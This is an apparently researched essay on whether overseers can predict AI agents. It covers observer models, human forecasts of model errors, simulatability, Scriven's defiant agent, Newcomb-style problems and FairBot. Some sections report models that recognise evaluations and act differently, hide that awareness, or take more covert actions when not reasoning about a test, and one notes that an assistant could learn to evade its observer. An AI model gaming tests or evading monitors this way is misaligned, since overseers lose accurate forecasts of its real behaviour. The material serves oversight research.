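| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 71% |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 58% |
| Outside models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 | 43% |

The observer judged past responses most accurately, but the activation oracle was best at predicting future ones. The oracle may have had an advantage because its training included predicting responses of this kind. The observer correctly answered only about 24 more prediction questions than the untrained assistant did, so most of its improvement was in judging past responses.

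One of the five main evaluations falls between forecasting and judging. The assistant estimates a quantity, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The observer then predicts whether the estimate would shift if the user had added that a high answer would trigger a donation to a bad cause. The evaluation also includes the reverse question of what would happen without the donation. The observer scored 0.890, so it can predict some responses to a changed prompt, at least when it has seen a response to the original.

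The last row of the table is the paper's main evidence for privileged access. Two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B as the observer and did much worse. (The paper's main text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, although the best run in its appendix scored 0.663.) But GLM-5.3 scored 0.828 without that training, so lack of access to Qwen's internals can't be the only reason these two models did badly. They also belong to different model families from Qwen, so the observer may have done better because it is more similar to Qwen. A model very similar to Qwen3.6-27B would have been a better comparison.

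This training changed the assistant too, despite the researchers' efforts to prevent it. When they sampled new responses to 120 training prompts, only 70% of the answers about what the assistant would do were still correct. Every other monitoring method worked better on the new assistant. Asking it directly, for example, gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. But because the roles are linked, an assistant that learned to deceive might pass the habit on to the observer. The paper advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because that could teach it to evade the observer.

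### Knowing the next reply but not the rate

A model can be good at predicting single replies but bad at predicting rates. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict single replies, then tested them on rates. Llama's accuracy on replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Much of the apparent conflict between these studies therefore comes from testing different abilities.

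Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that they have not yet tested. In their account, a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt already contains information about its coming reply, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. A rate across 100 situations isn't present in the activity for any one of them, so training can only teach the model to memorise the rate. The activation oracle's success at forecasting replies fits this explanation, since the oracle works from the model's internal activity.

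This explanation doesn't account for every disagreement. Naphade and colleagues found that models with no special training predicted themselves better than other models did. Blandfort and Pawar also tested untrained models, showing them the exact questions one at a time, and found an advantage of only 0.02. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Naphade and colleagues picked ones on which different models gave very different answers.

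In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar gave models exam questions and asked them to predict how well a different, named model would do. The forecasts fitted the forecaster's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model working on it, which affects its forecast for any model. This would make a model look better at predicting itself than at predicting others, even without self-knowledge.

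Blandfort and Pawar recommend that an overseer who can't measure a rate directly use the measured behaviour of a similar model or ask the agent about AI agents in general. Both methods assume that the agent behaves like existing AI systems. If the agent has a new ability, such as finding security flaws in suppliers' payment systems, no similar model has a record of using it, and the agent learned about AI assistants from text that describes less capable ones.

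## How well people and other models predict a model

An overseer who doesn't trust an agent's account of itself can ask a colleague who has used it for months, or another AI model, to predict what it will do. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the best forecast came from other models' measured behaviour, but only because those models had already faced the same situations. More often, a forecaster has to rely on a general idea of the agent, a few of its past answers, or an explanation it has given. If the Deep Blue argument applies to such forecasts, they should get worse as the capability gap between the agent and the forecaster grows.

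### Three reasons for a wrong guess

Suppose a clerk tries to predict which of 100 invoices the purchasing agent will approve, and gets 30 wrong. She may get some wrong because she doesn't know the agent's habits, such as rejecting every invoice without an order number, which she could learn by watching it for a week. She may get others wrong because she can't do the task herself. If the agent rejects a forgery that looks genuine to her, knowing its habits won't help. The rest may come from randomness, if the agent would approve an invoice on one run and reject it on the next.

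Only errors that come from being unable to do the task are due to a capability gap. An agent much less capable than the clerk could also have odd habits or behave randomly.

Randomness is the easiest of these to measure, because the clerk can run the agent on the same invoice many times. If the agent approves the invoice with probability *p*, the best possible forecast is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. When *p* is 80%, that limit is 80%, but two separate runs of the agent would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 68%. A copy of the agent using different random numbers would therefore predict it less well than a clerk who always predicts "approve".

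Clerks might predict an agent poorly because they don't know the agent or because they can't do its task. To separate these causes, a researcher could give half the clerks a list of the forged invoices. If those clerks predicted the agent better than the others, the difference would show how much being unable to spot forgeries reduced the others' accuracy.

### Where people expect a model to succeed

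Two studies from 2024 examined whether people can predict which questions a language model will get right. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of this, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from arithmetic to law. They didn't tell participants which model they were judging.

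For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimates for the other. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change them, and then used it to estimate what people would believe about eight models. Let *b* be the estimated belief that a model will answer a question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

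*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

and the researchers divided the average score by the highest one possible. The number *α* sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. With *α* = 1, the score suits someone who would use the model whenever she was at least 50% sure of it. With *α* = 99, it suits someone who would need to be 99% sure.

| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
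|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the less cautious user and worst for the more cautious one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. When *α* is 99, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about those questions. By this estimate, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed and gave Alpaca about 61%. A forecaster who gave every question a 62% chance would produce much the same pattern. She would score about 0.38 or 0.39 for every model in the last column, and higher in the other column for models that were right more often. The study is better evidence that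 people who have seen one of a model's answers, usually to an unrelated question, can't tell which questions it will fail.

Seeing a model answer one question can mislead people about how it will answer another, even when the two are closely related. Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, and people who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

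*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested whether models make their mistakes on the questions people find hard. The researchers gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, mostly in 15 different wordings. In a first study, people judged how hard the questions were. The researchers used these judgements to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

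Models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, so how hard people find a question is a useful guide to whether a model will get it wrong. But there was almost no level of difficulty below which models could be trusted to answer correctly. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and no LLaMA model got 60% of even the easiest questions right. A model that could add numbers with 50 digits might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the request was "3913 + 92 =".

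These failures on easy questions come from people not knowing the model, including how wording affects its answers, and from randomness in its output. They can't be due to a capability gap, because people could answer the questions themselves.

The newer models were also less likely to avoid a question they couldn't answer, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. People often accepted wrong answers as correct, including on questions they recognised as hard. Mistakes by both the model and the checker were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might have caught more errors.

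The models in the *Nature* study came out between 2020 and 2023, and the researchers excluded systems that use tools or reason at length. Newer models have stopped making some easy mistakes. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* reports that o1-mini and GPT-5 made no errors on a reading test where the earlier chatbots Bard and Gemini had made mistakes. This is only one test, and having fewer failures doesn't make the remaining ones easier to predict, because a user who sees a model fail once a year has little chance to learn what causes the failures.

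### Expecting too much of an opponent

People can also be wrong about a model because they overestimate it. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game for money. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, which players share if they tie. A player who expects the others to average 50 should choose around 30. If she expects them to reason the same way, she should go lower, and the same argument repeats until everyone chooses zero and nobody can gain by changing their number.

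Each student played against two other students and, separately, against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

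ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. The students who chose zero had badly mispredicted their opponents, but they still won. When a student chooses *x*, the winning target is 2(100 + *x*)/9. For a student who chose zero, the target was about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any other number below 50 would also have won. Mispredicting an opponent's action can be harmless when many of the actions the opponent might take lead to the same result.

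The evidence that some people expect models to reason perfectly is stronger than the evidence that people generally choose lower numbers against them. All the students played against people first, so some of the drop may have come from practice. In the three sessions where students had played several rounds before the comparison game against people, the average drop was only 4.1 points and was not statistically significant. The models are also old, and a current model might well choose differently.

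### A result that surprised researchers

A discovery about training suggests that specialists, like students, can fail to predict important model behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that researchers generally expected fine-tuning a model on a narrow task to change how it did that task and little else. Betley and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

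Owain Evans, a member of that team, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he wasn't aware of any theory or argument that had predicted the result. The team had also asked people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising, and the respondents didn't expect it. This was better than telling people the result and asking whether it surprised them, since people easily convince themselves afterwards that they would have known. But Evans called it "a little survey", so it can't show what proportion of researchers would have guessed correctly.

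The effect was hard to predict even after it was known, and someone who concluded from the original result that any model would show it would often have been wrong. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a replication in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became consistently misaligned, and another study in which the rate was well under 1%.

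Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether AI models can predict how training will change a model's behaviour. They trained 17 models on combinations of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. A forecaster saw a description of the model and examples from the dataset, then estimated the probability that training would make a particular kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. The test used the five most capable models, along with datasets that the researchers had held back.

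Leading AI models were poor at predicting a model's behavior when asked directly. On a test set where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. The best model, Opus 4.6, had an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models forecasting the effects of their own training did worse than chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed at these predictions because they lacked knowledge of how training data changes a model. Both are much more capable than the models they were trying to predict, which included GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, so a capability gap did not cause the failures.

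Chen and colleagues did better by having an AI model investigate the whole dataset and then combining four numbers in a simple formula:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour had appeared after earlier training runs
- how strongly the data pushed the model towards it
- how strongly the data pushed the model towards any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour
- how often the model misbehaved in this way before the training

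The researchers fitted the formula to results from the 12 less capable models. On the five more capable models, it had an AUROC of 0.80 and a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with an error of about 0.17 from always predicting the average rate of 22%. The formula relied mostly on the push towards misbehaviour of any kind, which someone who expects narrow training to have narrow effects would overlook. Records of less capable models can therefore help an overseer predict a more capable one, at least across the range of models in this study and for answers to multiple-choice questions.

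### Predicting with the help of an explanation

An overseer might predict a model better if it explained its answers. Researchers test this by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. The observer makes predictions with and without the model's explanation, and the value of the explanation is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

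An explanation can be useful in this sense without being a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 student volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and a related follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The instructions stressed that they should predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. The researchers made the follow-ups in several ways. For example, they could change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", or ask whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher.

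| How the follow-up was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a word such as "all" or "always" | 82% | 84% |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing the key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Asking an AI model to write one | 53% | 53% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by two percentage points over 700 questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When the follow-up changed an assumption, the volunteers did worse than a coin toss, whether or not they saw the explanation.

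The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question, but many dealt with something else. Some misled volunteers. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

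Hong and Roth also used two AI models as observers, which they called judges. The explanations appeared to help the judges much more than they helped the volunteers, with gains of about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But unlike the volunteers, the judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong prediction. The table averages the published results for the weaker judge across all types of follow-up.

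| | Predicting GPT-3.5 | Predicting GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted, without explanation | 50% | 53% |
| Questions attempted, with explanation | 87% | 84% |
| Correct when attempted, without explanation | 69% | 84% |
| Correct when attempted, with explanation | 72% | 86% |
| Correct out of all questions, without explanation | 35% | 44% |
| Correct out of all questions, with explanation | 64% | 74% |

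These averages are approximate because a few of the published figures contradict each other. In one case, they show the judge answering more questions correctly than it attempted. Still, most of the gain clearly came from the judge guessing more often. When it guessed, the explanation improved its accuracy by only two or three percentage points, about the same as the volunteers' improvement.

### Judges that solve the task themselves

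AI judges are much cheaper than human volunteers, so researchers increasingly use them to compare methods of explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a judge can often predict well without using the explanation. They asked language models to predict which categories text classifiers would assign to texts. One classifier labelled short biographies by occupation, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative.

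The classifier had got half of the test examples wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct category would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, judges matched it more than 70% of the time after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Even if such a judge matched every correct output, it must also have matched more than 40% of the mistakes, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. The judges seem to have been doing the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

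Adding explanations changed few of the judges' predictions. On the film reviews, the judges gave the correct category nearly every time, even though the classifier they were supposed to predict was wrong on half of them. Explicitly telling a judge to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations made the clearest difference on comments that the classifier had to sort into similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. These were harder to classify, so the judges had more to gain from information about the classifier.

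An earlier version of the test replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1" to prevent this shortcut, so that judges would have to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that revealed only which category each label stood for, such as "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier made its decisions. These scored higher than every real method of explaining the classifier by the concepts it used. A high simulatability score may therefore mean that the explanation revealed what the labels stood for.

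### Whether accuracy falls as the gap grows

The table of Hong and Roth's results shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4 more accurately than it predicted GPT-3.5, even though the capability gap was larger. This is probably because the questions were mostly general knowledge. A judge that can answer a question correctly can predict that the other model will too, and this works better for GPT-4 because GPT-4 is right more often.

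A simple model shows when this strategy stops working. Suppose an observer knows the correct answer to a share *k* of a set of yes-or-no questions. On those, she predicts that the agent will give the correct answer, and on the rest she tosses a coin. If the agent is right on a share *a* of every kind of question, her predictions are correct with probability

*ka* + (1 − *k*)/2.

| | Agent is right 70% of the time | Agent is right 95% of the time |
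|---|---|---|
| Observer knows 90% of the answers | 68% | 91% |
| Observer knows 20% of the answers | 54% | 59% |

An agent becomes easier to predict as it improves, as long as the observer can answer the questions herself. Her predictions become less accurate when the questions get too hard for her. People use more capable agents for harder work, so the agent's ability and the difficulty of the questions often increase together. An overseer who learned to predict an agent on routine invoices could be overconfident when it starts negotiating contracts she doesn't understand.

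None of these experiments isolates the errors caused by a capability gap. Hong and Roth varied both the judge and the model being predicted, but their two judges also differed in how willing they were to guess, and the questions weren't chosen to be too hard for the weaker judge. In the *Nature* study, people accepted wrong answers partly because the questions were too hard for them, but they were checking answers rather than predicting them. The grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero directly changed the observers' ability, but that study couldn't separate prediction from skill at chess.

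The experiment with the list of forged invoices would avoid these problems, because both groups of clerks would know the agent equally well and face the same randomness. It would require a task whose answers the researchers know but the observers can't work out. Researchers can arrange this by planting the forgeries themselves, but doing so becomes harder once the agent can solve problems that nobody else can.

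## Agents that respond to being predicted

The purchasing agent doesn't know that clerks are guessing which invoices it will approve, so their guesses can't affect its choices. A more capable agent might work out that someone is trying to predict its choices, and even what they predict. It could then choose differently, which might make it harder or easier to predict, depending on its goals.

### An agent that wants to prove the forecast wrong

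The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. More exactly, the person values surprising the predictor more than the difference between their best option and their worst. Scriven was writing about people, but he noted that a programmer could easily give a computer the same motive. His argument has four steps:

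1. The agent has all the information that the predictor will use.
2. The agent has time to work out what that information implies about its own choice.
3. If the information implies that the agent will choose option A, the agent discovers this and chooses something else.
4. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

Social scientists already knew that announcing a forecast can make it false, but a predictor can usually avoid this by keeping the forecast secret. Secrecy doesn't help against Scriven's agent, which can work out the forecast without hearing it. Reversing the forecast in expectation of defiance doesn't help either, because the agent would work out the reversal too.

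One objection is that a person could not defy a predictor who knew everything about them. Scriven replied with a thought experiment in which a predictor repeatedly announces whether he will turn his head left or right, and he always does the opposite. The predictor is only guessing, but each guess has an even chance of matching an all-knowing psychologist's forecast. After ten rounds, the chance that Scriven has never defied such a forecast is only about 1 in 1,000.

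Vaguer predictions can still be correct. Scriven accepted that anyone can predict that the agent will choose one of its available options or, if there are many, that it probably won't choose a particular one. Predictions of how often the agent will make a choice are less reliable, because an agent that works out that it is expected to turn left 70% of the time can turn left 30% of the time instead.

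### Who can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the agent can both do enough calculation. The predictor must be able to reach a forecast, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was a poor predictor, and the agent must be able to work out the same forecast. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does, and Scriven gave no reason to think that both requirements can be met at once.

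When an agent and its predictor each try to work out what the other will do, only the one with more computation can finish. Suppose the agent has to choose within a million steps of computation. A predictor with slightly more than a million can run a copy of the agent to the end and see what it chooses. The agent can't follow the predictor's whole calculation, because that would also take more than a million steps. If the agent instead gets ten million steps and the predictor only one million, the agent can follow everything the predictor does, but the predictor can't finish running the copy and has to guess.

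Lewis and Richardson therefore accepted that any given predictor may face some agent it can't predict, but denied that any one agent could defeat every possible predictor. They also considered an agent that could postpone its choice until it had worked out the predictor's forecast. If the predictor could also take as long as it needed, neither would ever finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to grant that such endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

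This reply is much less reassuring to an overseer who faces a large capability gap, because a hypothetical predictor that could outcalculate the agent doesn't help her if she can't do so herself. Lewis and Richardson's own argument implies that if the agent can finish its calculations and she can't finish hers, the agent can avoid being predicted. Scriven's conclusion then holds for her in practice, provided that the agent meets his other conditions.

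A more capable agent may still be unable to work out an overseer's forecast and defy it, because it needs to know what she knows, and she may have information it lacks. Scriven advised predictors in this position to save such information for an occasion that matters, because acting on a forecast can reveal the information behind it. A more capable agent also doesn't necessarily have more computing power than its overseer. If a company runs a purchasing agent on its own computers, it decides how many steps the agent gets and can run a copy for the same number. Given the same inputs and random numbers, the copy will make the same choice as the original, even if the original wants to defy the forecast. This stops working if the overseer tells the agent the result, because the agent then has an input that the copy didn't.

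The agent must also have a reason to defy its predictor. The purchasing agent's ordinary work doesn't reward it for surprising its overseer, though it would have good reason to surprise a supplier who was trying to guess the highest price it would pay.

### Agents that gain from being predictable

The standard example of an agent that benefits from being predictable is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. An agent can take one or both of two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box, and nothing if it has forecast that the agent will take both. One-boxers argue that agents who take only that box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both get $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both always adds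 $1,000 (*Dude, it's like you read my mind*). Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken one box, and quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that people divide almost evenly.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of programmers who know an AI system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If Newcomb's predictor were that accurate, one-boxers would get $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000.

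An overseer can be in the position of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an essay on decision theory, describes a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers but will run it only if the code shows that it will do so. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never being run. It could reason that its creator has already switched it on and skip the planting, just as a two-boxer reasons that the money is already there. A creator who foresaw this would never have run the agent.

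### When extra computing power makes an agent worse off

So far, the agent in Newcomb's problem hasn't known what the predictor forecast. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, it has enough computing power to find out. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail but understands in general how it makes decisions. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a forum post that works through formal versions, credits Gary Drescher with the statement of the problem and Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model. The agent loses as follows:

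1. It simulates the predictor and learns whether the large box is full.
2. It now regards the contents as a fixed fact that its choice can't affect.
3. Taking both boxes gains it $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty, so it takes both.
4. The predictor knows that an agent of this kind will reason like this, so it has left the large box empty.
5. The agent gets $1,000. If it had been unable to simulate the predictor, it might have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

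The predictor correctly predicted the action of an agent with far more computing power. It could do this without following the agent's calculations because every possible result would have led to the same choice.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's games in which a weaker player benefits in a similar way. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows little about the AI except that it is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to foresee this. The AI does, and its best reply is to write 1.

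The forum post shows that the trouble depends on the axioms each side uses as well as on computing power. Its agent and predictor both search for mathematical proofs about each other. In the version where the agent loses, it can search proofs of any length but uses only Peano Arithmetic, while the predictor uses stronger axioms but can search only proofs of limited length. The agent can work out the forecast but can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable, so it finds no proof that taking one box would mean that the box is full. When the two swap proof systems and limits, the agent can prove that the predictor's conclusions are true. It then concludes that its choice and the forecast must agree, and it takes one box.

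One commenter suggests that an agent with no reason to trust the predictor's axioms may be right to take both boxes. On this view, the losing agent isn't making a mistake, because it doesn't know about the link between its choice and the forecast.

Others want the agent to take one box anyway. Soares and Fallenstein recommend policy selection, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen in advance, as in updateless decision theory. In their example, a researcher can release a virus that would cost a stock-trading AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million. She will release the virus only if she is sure that the AI will pay. An AI that decides after seeing the virus will pay, because paying is cheaper, so she releases it. She does not release it if the AI has a policy of refusing.

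To make this work in Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent must choose its policy before it simulates the predictor. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing the policy with a logical inductor that has run only briefly. The agent doesn't know the forecast then, so it can still see that one-boxing is correlated with a full box. The predictor can follow this short calculation, so it fills the box. The agent later works out that the box is full and takes only that box, as its policy requires.

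The essay calls this proposal "just a dirty trick" because the agent must choose its policy at the right moment. Its beliefs may be almost arbitrary if it chooses too early, and it may already know the forecast if it chooses too late. The essay offers no general way to find that moment, and the method fails on at least one harder problem.

### Predicting a stronger program by proof

The weaker predictor in these examples knows how the agent makes decisions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how a program could get such knowledge by reading another program's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gains a point by defecting, whatever the other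 does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

Earlier researchers designed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The design is safe but fragile, because the program would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. Simulating the other player isn't a general solution either, because two programs that simulate each other would never finish running.

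Barasz and colleagues instead analyse a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Provided that its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, so it is natural to expect both to defect. In fact both cooperate, because of Löb's theorem, the same result that stops an agent from approving an exact copy of itself. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □ mean "there is a proof that":

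1. The second FairBot's code shows that □*A* → *B*, and the first one's code shows that □*B* → *A*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each, so □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" therefore has a proof.
4. Both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

This works even if the two programs are in different languages. FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect and get 3 points. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

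These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a similar result for programs that check only proofs up to a certain number of characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof, and both programs to defect.

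Critch's theorem also covers programs with different limits. If both programs follow a suitable rule of fairness, they cooperate whenever both limits are above a certain threshold. One program could therefore search a billion times further than the other, and the weaker one would still predict it correctly. The weaker program only has to prove that the stronger one will cooperate if it finds a certain proof, and that such a proof exists within its limit, so it doesn't have to retrace the stronger program's search. The theorem doesn't give a figure for the threshold, which could be very large.

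For this method to work, a program must have access to the code that the other program will actually run, and that code must contain a rule that leads from a proof to an action, such as "if this proof exists, cooperate". The programs must also share enough logic to prove the same facts about each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the FairBot proof for agents whose policies are programs. Such agents can meet these conditions.

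The developer of a trained neural network can hand over the whole network as a file, but no line in the file states when the network will cooperate. To prove what the network will do for every opponent, or every invoice, an overseer would have to derive its behaviour from its billions of numbers in a manageable number of steps, and researchers have no general way to do this. The network could output a statement that it will cooperate, but that statement wouldn't constrain its later choice. A developer could wrap the network in a short program that provably enforces a rule, such as blocking payments above $10,000, but the proof would cover only that rule.

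### Models that recognise tests

AI models already respond to one kind of prediction. Developers test a model to forecast how it will behave in use, but models can often detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, perhaps because its training rewarded extra care in such situations, this can make the forecast wrong. This can happen even if the model, unlike Scriven's agent, has no wish to defy its predictor.

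Models have become good at recognising tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use better than chance, though the best did worse than a simple human baseline. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often understood exactly what they were for. More recently, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all conventional tests.

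A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six open-weight models to distinguish test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each model. But when they gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, a grading model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. How test-like a question appeared in a model's internal activity barely predicted whether the response would mention testing. The AUROC may partly reflect differences in subject and style, because benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chat.

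Anthropic has found that its own models can be aware of being tested without expressing it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity suggested awareness but its output didn't in 6.5% of conversation turns. The awareness appeared only in the output in 0.8% of turns. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 also had significant rates of awareness that it did not always express. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models had.

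An agent's awareness of being tested matters for forecasting only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model almost never misbehaved in tests, but when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports a similar result in tests of scheming: models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning.

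These experiments are the best available evidence of cause and effect, but altering a model's internal activity can do other damage. Heidari and colleagues found that strong alterations made one model return empty responses. Models also don't always behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of detecting tests, changing behaviour and responding to attempts at control. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between its experiments was statistically significant. A high detection rate therefore suggests that a forecast may be wrong, but doesn't show by how much.

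### How recognition biases a forecast

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of conversations. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

An overseer measures this rate in tests, where *s* may be much higher than in real use. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| | Tests | Real use |
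|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the model suspects a test | 90% | 5% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't | 2% | 2% |
| Overall misbehaviour | 0.29% | 1.9% |

The real rate is more than six times the forecast. Running more tests would only measure the 0.29% more precisely. The error is the difference between the two values of *s*, multiplied by the difference between *b* and *a*, so it disappears if either difference is zero. The error could also go the other way. The title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* refers to models that misbehave in tests to please researchers, and tests would make such a model look worse than it is.

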